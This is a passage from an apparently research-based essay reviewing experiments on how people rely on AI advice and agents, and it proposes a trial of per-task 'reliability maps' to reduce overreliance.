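An accurate map helps only if people act on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) came closest to testing whether they do. The researchers gave participants an AI's answers along with short notes on the kinds of cases the AI often got wrong.

### Notices about an AI's weak spots

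The 225 participants, all paid online workers, each either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorted satellite images into ten classes, or identified birds of ten species. For each job, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and the notices. That made nine groups of 25 people, before Cabrera and colleagues dropped 16 participants for inattention or very low scores.

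Each participant labelled 30 items. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and the AI got 19 of them right. The other ten were five each of two types that the AI handled poorly, and it got two right of one type and one of the other. The third group of participants saw a notice on those ten items. For reviews, the notice gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review, 40% or 20%. For pictures, it gave the two classes that the AI confused and how often it confused them.

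| Job | Weak groups | AI with notices, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points more accurate |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points more accurate |

The gain on birds only just reached statistical significance. People sorting satellite images were right about 90% of the time on their own, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to improve their accuracy.

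The relevant comparison for a reliability map is between the two groups who had the AI, with and without notices. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three jobs, so the gains in the table may come as much from the AI as from the notices. The notices could still help, since a moderate benefit can easily go undetected in groups of 25.

People clearly did better than the AI alone only on the woodpeckers. There, people who saw the AI's answers without a notice did worse than people with no AI, and the notices removed that loss. On the reviews, the notices didn't improve accuracy in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but couldn't tell whether to overrule it.

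Yet participants could have done better by accepting the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversing them on every flagged one. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. This rule would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 73%, and even with the notices participants averaged less than that, so few of them can have followed the rule.

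More of the gain came from items with no notice. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw notices on other items relied on the AI more on these, perhaps because an AI looks more predictable when its mistakes fall into known categories. This fits the prediction that a map will increase reliance in strong cells, but the support is modest because on these items too they report no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI.

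The notices had no significant effect on how far people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. If the notices changed behaviour, they did so without changing stated trust. Masalonis's training of air traffic controllers may have done the same.

An introductory screen overstated the AI's accuracy, which favours the notices. It gave 90%, but accuracy on the 30 items was 73%, and only the group shown the notices then received information that corrected the figure. Cabrera and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because both groups with the AI read the same inflated figure. But if the screen had given 73%, the group without notices might have been warier and the gap between the groups smaller. The set-up is reasonably realistic, since an overall score will often overstate how well an agent does on a particular user's work.

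People also needed practice. On the reviews, the group with notices started out about as accurate as the group with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 points per item, or about 18 points over the session. On the birds, its accuracy rose half as fast. A ten-task trial of a map could miss much of its effect.

### One overall figure, or one that changes

A product may give users a single accuracy figure. Yin and colleagues (2019) compared the accuracy people read about with the accuracy they then saw. According to the summary by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, the stated figure significantly affected trust, but the effect faded quickly once people had seen the model work. Cabrera and colleagues add that people agreed with the AI slightly less when they observed lower accuracy.

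It makes sense for users to trust their experience over a label when that experience is good evidence, but with an agent it often isn't, because they may never find out that a report was wrong.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe a model of memory that could explain the fading. In the model, people decide whether to use an automated aid by recalling similar occasions. Leaving out random noise, the strength of a memory is

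log Σ t^(−d)

where each t is the time since one encounter with the thing remembered, and d is the rate of forgetting. If d is 0.5, an encounter one task ago adds 1 to the sum and an encounter 100 tasks ago adds 0.1. A figure that users read once, during training, would soon count for little against recent experience. Lebiere and colleagues fitted the model to people choosing between a fast aid that was right 70% of the time and a slower one that was always right, so its application to maps is an extrapolation. It does give a reason to show the figure every time a user delegates.

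A single accuracy figure can also raise reliance when it shouldn't. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites an earlier finding that people relied more on an AI when shown any accuracy figure, even one of 50% on a choice between two answers, which is no better than chance.

In other cases people make too little use of the figure. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out a missing panel. The screen showed that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. Participants were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI did as well on these puzzles as it had before, they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. Even with the AI's accuracy on screen, each extra point of confidence in their first answer,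 on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's conflicting answer by 42%.

In McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the network's accuracy better.

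This is better evidence for a map than Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, because the participants were experts and those given more specific information did significantly better than those given only an overall figure. But pilots soon find out whether their response to icing is working, while an office worker who sends a client the wrong total may not hear about it for weeks. The display also updated as conditions changed during the flight, whereas a map cell shows the same number for an easy invoice and a hard one.

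### Teaching people where an AI fails

A map can also be taught in a lesson before work begins. In a 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages by either typing an answer or pressing a button to let an AI answer. Workers who had a lesson first had to choose without seeing the AI's answer, much as people do when they delegate. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

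One group of 50 people worked through nine examples. After each, they learned whether the AI had been right, saw related examples and typical words from the same topic, and wrote a rule for themselves. The rules stayed on screen during the test. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the words of an answer matched the correct one. The group averaged 58.2, and another 50 people who could see the AI's answers but had no lesson averaged 57.6.

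Only half of the people taught this way wrote accurate rules about the AI, such as that it was bad at politics. Those who did averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the others. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may both write better rules and answer better.

People who knew the rules didn't always follow them. Because the AI never failed on its good topics, anyone who handed over only questions on those topics would have scored 100 on them. People with accurate rules scored 53.4 on the questions they handed over, not far above the 46.7 that the AI would have scored on the whole test. On the questions they kept, they scored 73.9, compared with 57.6 for people without a lesson. They seem to have learned when to rely on themselves better than when to rely on the AI.

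Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the lessons. Their software searches for groups of similar cases where people's habits of using or ignoring the AI lower their accuracy, and a language model describes each group. A trainee does one case from a group, learns whether the AI was right, and sees the group's description, how accurate people and the AI each are on it, and advice on whether to rely on the AI.

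In the first test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with 50 people in each condition. Those who had the AI but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time. Those who had the AI and took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, a significant improvement, and better than either people alone (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). They also took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8.

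Everyone in the experiment, including those without lessons, had first read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. That card is nearly a reliability map, so the experiment measured what lessons add to a map. People who had the AI and the card did no better than people working alone, and the card's contents suggest why:

| Kind of image on the card | AI's accuracy | Can the user tell beforehand? |
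|---|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% | No |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% | No |
| No traffic lights | 86% | No |
| No cars | 83% | Usually |
| Few pedestrians | 76% | Usually |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% | Yes |

The AI was weakest on images with one to four traffic lights, but people could only tell that an image belonged in that row if they already knew the answer. The rows they could use ranged only from 75% to 83%, close to the AI's stated average of 78%, so people had little reason to treat any image differently.

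In the second test, people answered exam questions on 14 subjects with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons made no difference, as people scored 75.0% with the AI and 74.4% with the AI and lessons. GPT-3.5 also wrote an explanation for each answer, and these explanations often included statements of uncertainty. People scored only 52.8% on their own, against 72.9% for the AI, and learning that the AI is bad at a subject doesn't help someone who can't answer the question either.

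Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why teaching had failed with the language model. They found that teaching improved people's predictions of whether the model would answer a question correctly, but not the accuracy of people's final answers. Better predictions could still be useful in an office, because a worker who knows that an agent is likely to fail can pass the job to a colleague.

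### Confidence in each answer

An interface can also show a new figure for every answer instead of a fixed one for each type of task. Cohen and colleagues tried this with 100 people and ten hard visual puzzles, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone scored 24.6%. Those who saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. The group that also saw the probability the AI gave each option scored highest, but with only 20 people in each group, the differences between kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

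The researchers then used the same answers to calculate the score of a simple program that accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its top option a probability more than a set margin above the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The program would have scored 69.5%, 9 points more than the people who saw those probabilities. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so the program's advantage might shrink on new puzzles, but it suggests that people didn't use all the useful information on the screen.

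With logic questions from a law-school entrance test, the probabilities didn't help at all. Another 80 people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
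| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The researchers' choice of questions may have made the probabilities less useful. They picked items so that the AI would be wrong on exactly four out of ten. If the AI normally makes fewer mistakes, answers with a stated 80% chance of being correct would have been right less than 80% of the time in the experiment. The success rate in a map cell would also be too high for a user who kept giving the agent unusually hard tasks.

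### Explanations and prompts to think first

Only the people who read the AI's explanations of the logic questions did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, and they still corrected fewer than half of its errors. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. On the visual puzzles, people who read an explanation corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. In the experiment with 27 people, explanations raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy.

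Other experiments give mixed results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants did eight question-answering tasks with an assistant that was right half the time, though they weren't told this. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covers about 6,400 decisions, the style of explanation changed how often people followed an AI's predictions but had no significant effect on how often people decided correctly.

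Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by showing the answer after a delay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites evidence that this can reduce overreliance but make the system less convenient or satisfying to use.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't always stop them from following the AI when it is wrong. Cao and colleagues had 50 people judge whether photographs showed skin cancer or something benign, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, people switched in 46 out of 86 cases.

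Maps, explanations and forcing affect different quantities in the acceptance rule. A map gives an estimate of p, the chance that the work is right, which helps users choose what to check. A good explanation lowers v, the effort a check takes, or raises d, the chance that the check finds an error. Forcing makes people work harder on each check, which raises v but may also raise d.

A map can also show where a forcing prompt is worth using. In the invented office with four types of task, a two-minute prompt before each of the 400 tasks would take 800 minutes, while the map saves 420. If an error wastes 60 minutes, the user should check only contracts, so the office could limit the prompt to those. Each contract has a 45% chance of an error, and finding one saves 30 minutes, so the two-minute prompt saves time overall only if it raises the chance of finding an error from 80% to about 95%.

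Forcing also has to take a different form with an agent, because people who had to work out their own answer first would be doing the job they wanted to hand over. A designer could instead ask them for a rough expectation, such as whether the total should be nearer £10,000 or £100,000. That seems easy enough to be worth testing.

### What to put on the screen

A map could appear before users delegate, beside the finished work, or at both points. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) presented their lessons beforehand. Cabrera and colleagues put their notices beside the AI's answers, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could see the aid's confidence as they flew. None of these studies compared the same information at two points, so the case for showing it at both rests on the decisions users have to make. They need the figure before delegating to decide whether to do a task themselves, and again afterwards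 to decide how much to check the result.

The evidence on percentages and counts comes mainly from Cao and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, one saw a percentage corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, and one saw the corrected figure as counts. Only the people shown counts switched to the AI's answer more readily when the AI was more confident. But no format significantly reduced switching to wrong answers. In cases where switching meant taking a wrong answer, people shown counts switched 57% of the time, and people shown no confidence figure switched 44% of the time.

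The display with counts also changed the numbers people saw. It turned a confidence of 72% into a statement that, in 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 benign and 51 of those would actually be benign. A reader who noticed only the last number saw 51 where others saw 72. By the same method, 95% would become about 90. The gap between the two cases grows from 23 points to 39, and people may have responded to that wider gap rather than to the counts themselves. A map can use a simpler statement, such as "right on 18 of 20 tasks like this".

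Such a count also shows the sample size, which a percentage doesn't. Both 18 out of 20 and 270 out of 300 are 90%, but only the second is enough evidence to leave work unchecked at a threshold of 79%. Biswas and colleagues recommend telling users how many examples a figure is based on, but they didn't test the idea. Users may well ignore the sample size, so a designer could show the lower end of the 95% interval as the main figure, though this would make some good cells look worse than they are.

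It is harder to settle whether a map should show every cell or only the weak ones. Cabrera and colleagues flagged only weak groups because people tend to ignore constant warnings. But if a map flags only weak cells, untested tasks also look safe.

Warnings about weak cells also catch only part of the problem. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which groups of questions are worth warning people about:

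coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

In the invented office, the agent gets 70 of 100 invoices wrong, which is half of its 140 errors, so invoices have a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 2.3. For contracts, the figures are 32% and 0.8. Stringham and colleagues use an error-ratio cut-off of 0.5, which selects types where the model is wrong at least a third of the time. Warnings on invoices and contracts would cover 82% of the agent's errors.

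Real models can have more scattered weaknesses. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems above the cut-off, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Even users who followed a warning about that group perfectly would have had no warning about almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

The right acceptance threshold also depends on the user, as Stringham and colleagues recognise when they mention medical diagnosis. A threshold of 79% corresponds to an error ratio of 0.27, and a threshold of 99% to one of 0.01. So a sensible default is to show users the whole map before they delegate, and to put a warning beside finished work only if the reliability in its cell of the map is below the threshold for that user and job.

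In their 2023 experiments, Mozannar and colleagues also showed people a panel beside some of the AI's answers that recommended using or ignoring them. The results were mixed, and it remains unclear whether such advice helps. On the exam questions, people who had only the recommendations scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for people who had neither recommendations nor lessons, and took 6 seconds longer per question. The drop in score wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the traffic lights, people who had only the recommendations scored 81.4%, compared with 77.2% for people who had neither, but this gain wasn't significant either. People who had both scored 79.9%, compared with 82.6% for people who had only the lessons.

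Those recommendations covered only whom to believe. An agent's map could include more practical advice, such as "compare the totals with the supplier's statement". Advice of this kind would have helped Cabrera and colleagues' participants more than knowing that the AI was 20% accurate. The interface could also apply the rule itself, as Cohen and colleagues' program did, by sending all work from weak cells to a reviewer. That would first require knowing how serious an error would be.

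### What carries over to agents

In most of these experiments, people classified something. They saw one picture or question and one answer from the AI, which they could judge in seconds or minutes. If the AI had confused two woodpeckers, they could find the correct alternative from the notice. Someone checking an agent's invoices can't tell from a general warning which of 60 lines is wrong. People will probably correct fewer flagged errors in an agent's work than they did in these experiments, unless the warning shows where to look.

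On the other hand, users of agents have more options than the participants, who could only accept an answer or replace it with their own. A worker can keep the task, give the agent a smaller part of it, run a test or ask a colleague. Some of the null results, such as the one for GPT-3.5, may be due more to the lack of these options than to participants' failure to understand where the AI was weak.

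The greater reliance on unflagged items seems more likely to carry over, since accepting good work takes less effort than finding bad work. If it does, a map's first visible effect may be less checking in its strong cells, with a smaller improvement in the weak ones. That would be worthwhile in the invented office.

Accuracy scores might not show such a benefit at all, because these experiments mostly counted right answers and treated every mistake as equally bad. Cabrera and colleagues also recorded how long people took, but the times varied too much to use, probably because online workers take breaks.

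*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* points out that deciding to hand over a whole task differs from taking advice on an answer, because an agent given the whole task plans and acts for the user. Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment is the nearest match to that decision, because people chose before they saw any output. It is also the clearest case of people failing to follow rules they had written themselves.

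Biswas and colleagues' experiment, in which one assistant did three kinds of task, gives some reason to expect that a map could affect this choice. People who believed the assistant was more accurate delegated more, even after accounting for their confidence in themselves. In their statistical model, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for someone who put the assistant's accuracy at 90% as for someone who put it at 30%. They therefore propose showing reliability by domain. But they didn't show participants any such figures, and a belief formed by watching an assistant succeed may influence people more than a number does.

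Stakes may change people's behaviour too. In the skin-cancer experiment, people's first answer was "cancer" in 59% of cases, although only 20% of the photographs showed it and they had been given the base rate in training. Someone who fears one kind of mistake much more than another may override an accurate figure, and may be right to. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who used an agent for everyday jobs most wanted to approve actions that other people would see and that they couldn't undo. Users can't learn from a success rate whether an action can be undone, so the map should show that separately.

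None of these experiments showed people an agent's measured success rate on each type of work and then recorded what they delegated and what they checked. In February 2026 Rabanser and colleagues still listed as an open question whether reliability figures from repeated tests would calibrate users' trust better than an agent's stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues' results don't answer it, because their probabilities came from the model and described single answers. A measured success rate for invoices in general may be more accurate on average than the agent's stated confidence but no help in finding the invoice it got wrong, because only the stated confidence can vary from one invoice to the next.

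## Testing whether overreliance on an agent has fallen

To tell whether a reliability map had helped users, a trial would need to measure more than the number of errors they accept. Suppose an agent returns 200 results, 100 of a type it gets right half the time and 100 of a type it gets right 95% of the time. Without the map, users accept 80% of each type unchecked, and 44 errors pass. With the map, they accept 40% of the weak type and 98% of the strong type unchecked, and about 25 errors pass.

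| Invented example, 200 results | No map | Map | No map, as many checks as with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked errors, weak cell | 40 | 20 | 34.5 |
| Unchecked errors, strong cell | 4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Results checked | 40 | 62 | 62 |
| Minutes lost | 3,236 | 2,888 | 3,201 |

Part of the improvement comes from extra checking. The last column shows users who also make 62 checks but choose which results to check at random. They let 38 errors pass, so of the 19 errors that the map's users avoid, about 6 are due to checking more and 13 to checking the right type of work. Telling users to check more could have avoided the first 6 without the map.

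The bottom row uses the earlier values from the acceptance rule, with an hour lost for each uncaught error. Unchecked errors fall by 43% with the map, but lost time falls by only 11%, because users spend time finding and fixing errors and still miss some.

With the map, users avoid 20 errors in the weak cell but let 0.9 more pass in the strong one. Total harm therefore rises if an error in the strong cell does over 22 times as much harm as one in the weak cell. Once checking and repair time are counted too, the map stops being worthwhile at about nine times. The harm from an error could easily differ by that much between payments to suppliers and notes for a team meeting.

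### Four outcomes to record

The trial should record these outcomes separately for each cell:

- wrong work accepted, split into errors that nobody looked for and errors that a check missed
- right work rejected, meaning correct results that users discard, redo or spoil by editing
- checking effort, in minutes
- final loss, which adds the harm from remaining errors to the time spent on checks, repairs and tasks done by hand

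Final loss shows whether users are better off, and the other three measures help explain why. Final loss needs a benchmark, since no user can avoid every loss. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with what they could achieve by optimally combining their own predictions with the AI's recommendations. In the example, someone who knows both success rates does best by checking everything in the weak cell and nothing in the strong one, which loses 2,600 minutes. Users without a map lose 636 minutes more than that, and the map removes about 55% of that excess.

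### What trust scores and agreement rates miss

Asking users how much they rely on an agent is much easier than measuring what they do, but the answers are a poor substitute. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a reliance questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

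Many studies also test trust in a way that can't reveal overtrust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on calibrating trust and found that researchers most often checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks in one cell and 50% in another. Someone who expects 99% and 90% would pass that test but would leave far too much of the agent's work in the weaker cell unchecked.

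Only 18 of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, people could inspect images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an automated aid. The researchers calculated the best number of images to delegate, and in one condition 18 counted as too many and 10 as too few. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not reflect trust, but a trial of reliance should count it even if it doesn't.

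Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they mix good reliance with bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, including those the person would have made anyway. The switch fraction excludes those cases, because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the system was right. In the example above, the users with a map and the users who check at random both accept 69% of the agent's work unchecked, but one group lets 25 errors through and the other 38.

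Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two kinds of reliance. People answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again, which gives two measures:

relative AI reliance = times a wrong person switched to right advice / times a wrong person got right advice

relative self-reliance = times a right person rejected wrong advice / times a right person got wrong advice

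They tried these measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was wrong on half the reviews, and some participants saw which words had influenced it. With these explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). A single accuracy score would not have shown that the benefit came from accepting more good advice.

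A score that combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice can rise even if users get no better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without (40%). If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user follows 70% of its advice at random, the user responds appropriately 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Following 80% of the advice, still at random, raises the score to 68%.

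Schemmer and colleagues' measures are hard to apply to an agent because they require the person to answer first, and someone who has already reconciled a set of invoices has no reason to delegate the job. A trial can use random assignment instead of that first answer, because the group without a reliability map shows what similar users do without one.

There may also be no single moment at which a user accepts an agent's work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people revise an LLM's output over several turns and may keep one paragraph but reject another. They recommend planting errors, tracking whether users verify the output, measuring how much users edit it, and checking afterwards whether users achieved their goal. The paper defines overreliance by outcome, so anyone who relies on a model and fails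 to get the desired result has overrelied, even if the cause was bad luck. It is therefore better to average these outcomes over many tasks.

### What people do when an agent makes a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

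Three of the six plans had faults, but only 3% to 21% of the participants who couldn't edit the plans withheld trust from the faulty ones. One faulty plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent missed a trade every time. At least 80% of these participants still trusted that plan.

But trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The credit card plan was also imperfect, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time without help. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, so He and colleagues counted the roughly 80% of people who trusted it as well calibrated. When the agent carried out that plan without help, though, it usually chose the wrong itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. Participants had been asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, so most of that trust was misplaced. A trial should therefore compare people's reliance with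 the agent's finished work.

Taking part in planning or execution didn't calibrate people's trust, and its effect on results was mixed. When people who used the original plan could approve or change each action, the success rate for the trip rose from 6% to 23%. But when people could edit the plan for setting an alarm and the agent then carried it out alone, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. Some people had spoiled a good plan. Counting only the errors people fixed would have missed this harm.

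The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. But people may still miss faults in a tidy plan, since newer models also write tidy plans.

### Who checks, and how

Some people seem to check all of a chatbot's answers, and others none. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted websites that didn't use AI for every question, and 63 did so for none. How often people checked did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

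People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, so trust had little relation to overall accuracy. Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy either, so a trial can't use the number of checks to measure how many errors people catch.

Yazan and colleagues found that people were more likely to consult an ordinary website if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. A map might help by making that belief more accurate. But they asked people to rate the difficulty after each answer, so in some cases the search may have influenced the rating.

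How people copy and edit a chatbot's text can also suggest overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them. While planning the trip, people who kept many of the mistakes usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the quiz, some people hesitated before consulting the chatbot but still accepted its wrong answer.

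These patterns could help explain how a map changes people's work, but they don't prove overreliance, because pasting a correct paragraph without editing it is efficient. Some of the patterns also rest on very few people. The group that hesitated had only nine. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and said that those who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less, which may have encouraged some to rely on it.

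### What approval rates reveal about real users

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover real work but are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. It also reports that auto mode, which lets the agent run longer without interruption, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

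The 97% approval rate can't show whether users review requests well. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. Users who approve 97% refuse 300, which could include all the harmful requests or none of them. To find out, someone has to establish which requests were harmful.

Experienced users let the agent do more without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% by the time users have had 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Users may be learning to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every action. They may also be giving the agent harder work, which goes wrong more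 often. The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

### The missing trial

Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a more recent review, reports clear gaps in how researchers measure reliance in applied settings. A trial of reliability maps could start with recorded office work and people who do that work for a living.

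Each participant would attend six weekly sessions and handle 40 tasks of eight types in each. For every task, they could do the work themselves, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check. Their pay would fall with the time they took and the errors they let through, and the screen would show how much an error on each task would cost. In the first session nobody would have a map, and everyone would do a few tasks of each type by hand so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to five groups:

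| Group | What participants see | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| No map | The agent's results only | How much do people learn from experience? |
| Overall score | One success rate for all tasks | Is a single figure enough? |
| Win-rate map | How often voters preferred the agent's answers, by task type | Can votes replace measured success? |
| Success-rate map | How often the agent succeeded, by task type | Does an accurate map help? |
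| Shuffled map | The same success rates, attached to the wrong task types | Do the figures matter, or only the display? |

The trial must include task types on which the win-rate and success-rate maps differ, or it won't show which map is better. Data files and invoices would work, since they ranked in opposite orders on the two measures in the earlier example.

The trial should use errors the agent made itself. Planted errors are easier to count, but the researchers decide how visible they are. To give all the groups the same errors, the researchers could run the agent beforehand, mark its work and show everyone the recorded results. They should keep the natural mix of right and wrong answers so that the success rates on the map remain true. Participants can't correct a recorded agent halfway through a job, so a second trial with a live agent would have to cover that.

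Participants should learn about uncaught errors as late as they would at work. If they saw the right answer after every task, the group without a map would learn the agent's weaknesses much faster than office workers could.

After the third session, the researchers would replace the model with one that was better at one task type where the old model was weak and worse at one where it was strong. They would update the accurate maps immediately for most participants, but one session late for half of the success-rate group. The late group's extra losses would measure the harm done by an outdated map.

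Shuffled maps are meant to mislead people, so an office shouldn't run this part of the trial on live work. With recorded tasks, the mistakes wouldn't reach clients, and the researchers could explain the deception at the end.

### How many people it would take

The large differences between people who always check and people who never do make a map's effect hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference, each group needs about

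n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

participants, where σ is the standard deviation between people and δ is the difference to detect. If the share of wrong work that people accept has a standard deviation of 40 points, a little less than the spread in Yazan and colleagues' checking data, it takes about 250 people per group to detect a 10-point difference. With 25 per group, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with notices about an AI's weak spots, the difference would have to be about 32 points.

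Giving each person more tasks does little to reduce the number of people needed, but adjusting for their behaviour in the first session can. If that behaviour has a correlation of 0.8 with their later behaviour, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The trial then needs about 90 people per group, or 450 altogether instead of 1,250.

### Which result would support which claim

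The experiment would show that maps reduce overreliance only if the success-rate group accepted less wrong work in the weak cells than the group without a map, and also had a lower final loss. The researchers should commit in advance to final loss as the main outcome, because with five groups and eight task types, some comparison will probably look impressive by chance.

If the accurate map reduced errors, the shuffled map would help explain why. If the shuffled map reduced them just as much, people were probably treating the table of percentages as a general warning, and a simple reminder to check might work as well. If people with the shuffled map did worse than people with no map, the figures do influence reliance, and a badly measured map can be worse than no map.

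If the overall score worked as well as the success-rate map, it would be hard to justify measuring each task type separately, at least for that office. The success-rate map should outperform the win-rate map mainly on the task types where the two disagree. If the win-rate map led to equally good decisions on those task types, that would count against the argument that win rates measure the wrong thing, unless participants had ignored both maps.

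A map might change how much people check the agent's work without lowering their final loss. If they checked more in the weak cells but caught few of the errors there, they would need better tools for checking. If they caught those errors but lost the benefit by letting more unchecked mistakes through in the strong cells, the map would need to account for how much harm errors do. If only their trust ratings changed, the map would have failed, even if they said they understood the agent well.

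The later sessions would test whether the benefit lasts. If the group without a map caught up by the third session, maps would be useful mainly to new users. After the model changed, researchers could count how many tasks people took to adjust to the map's new figures. This would test whether reliance lags behind an updated map, which is the least certain of the earlier predictions.

### Simulated users are not yet a substitute

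Having language models play the participants would be much cheaper. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) checked this idea against Rel-A.I., an earlier study of people's reliance on AI. Its participants saw the beginning of an agent's answer and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look the question up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the agent sounded very sure, fairly sure or unsure, so the models had 15 reliance rates to reproduce.

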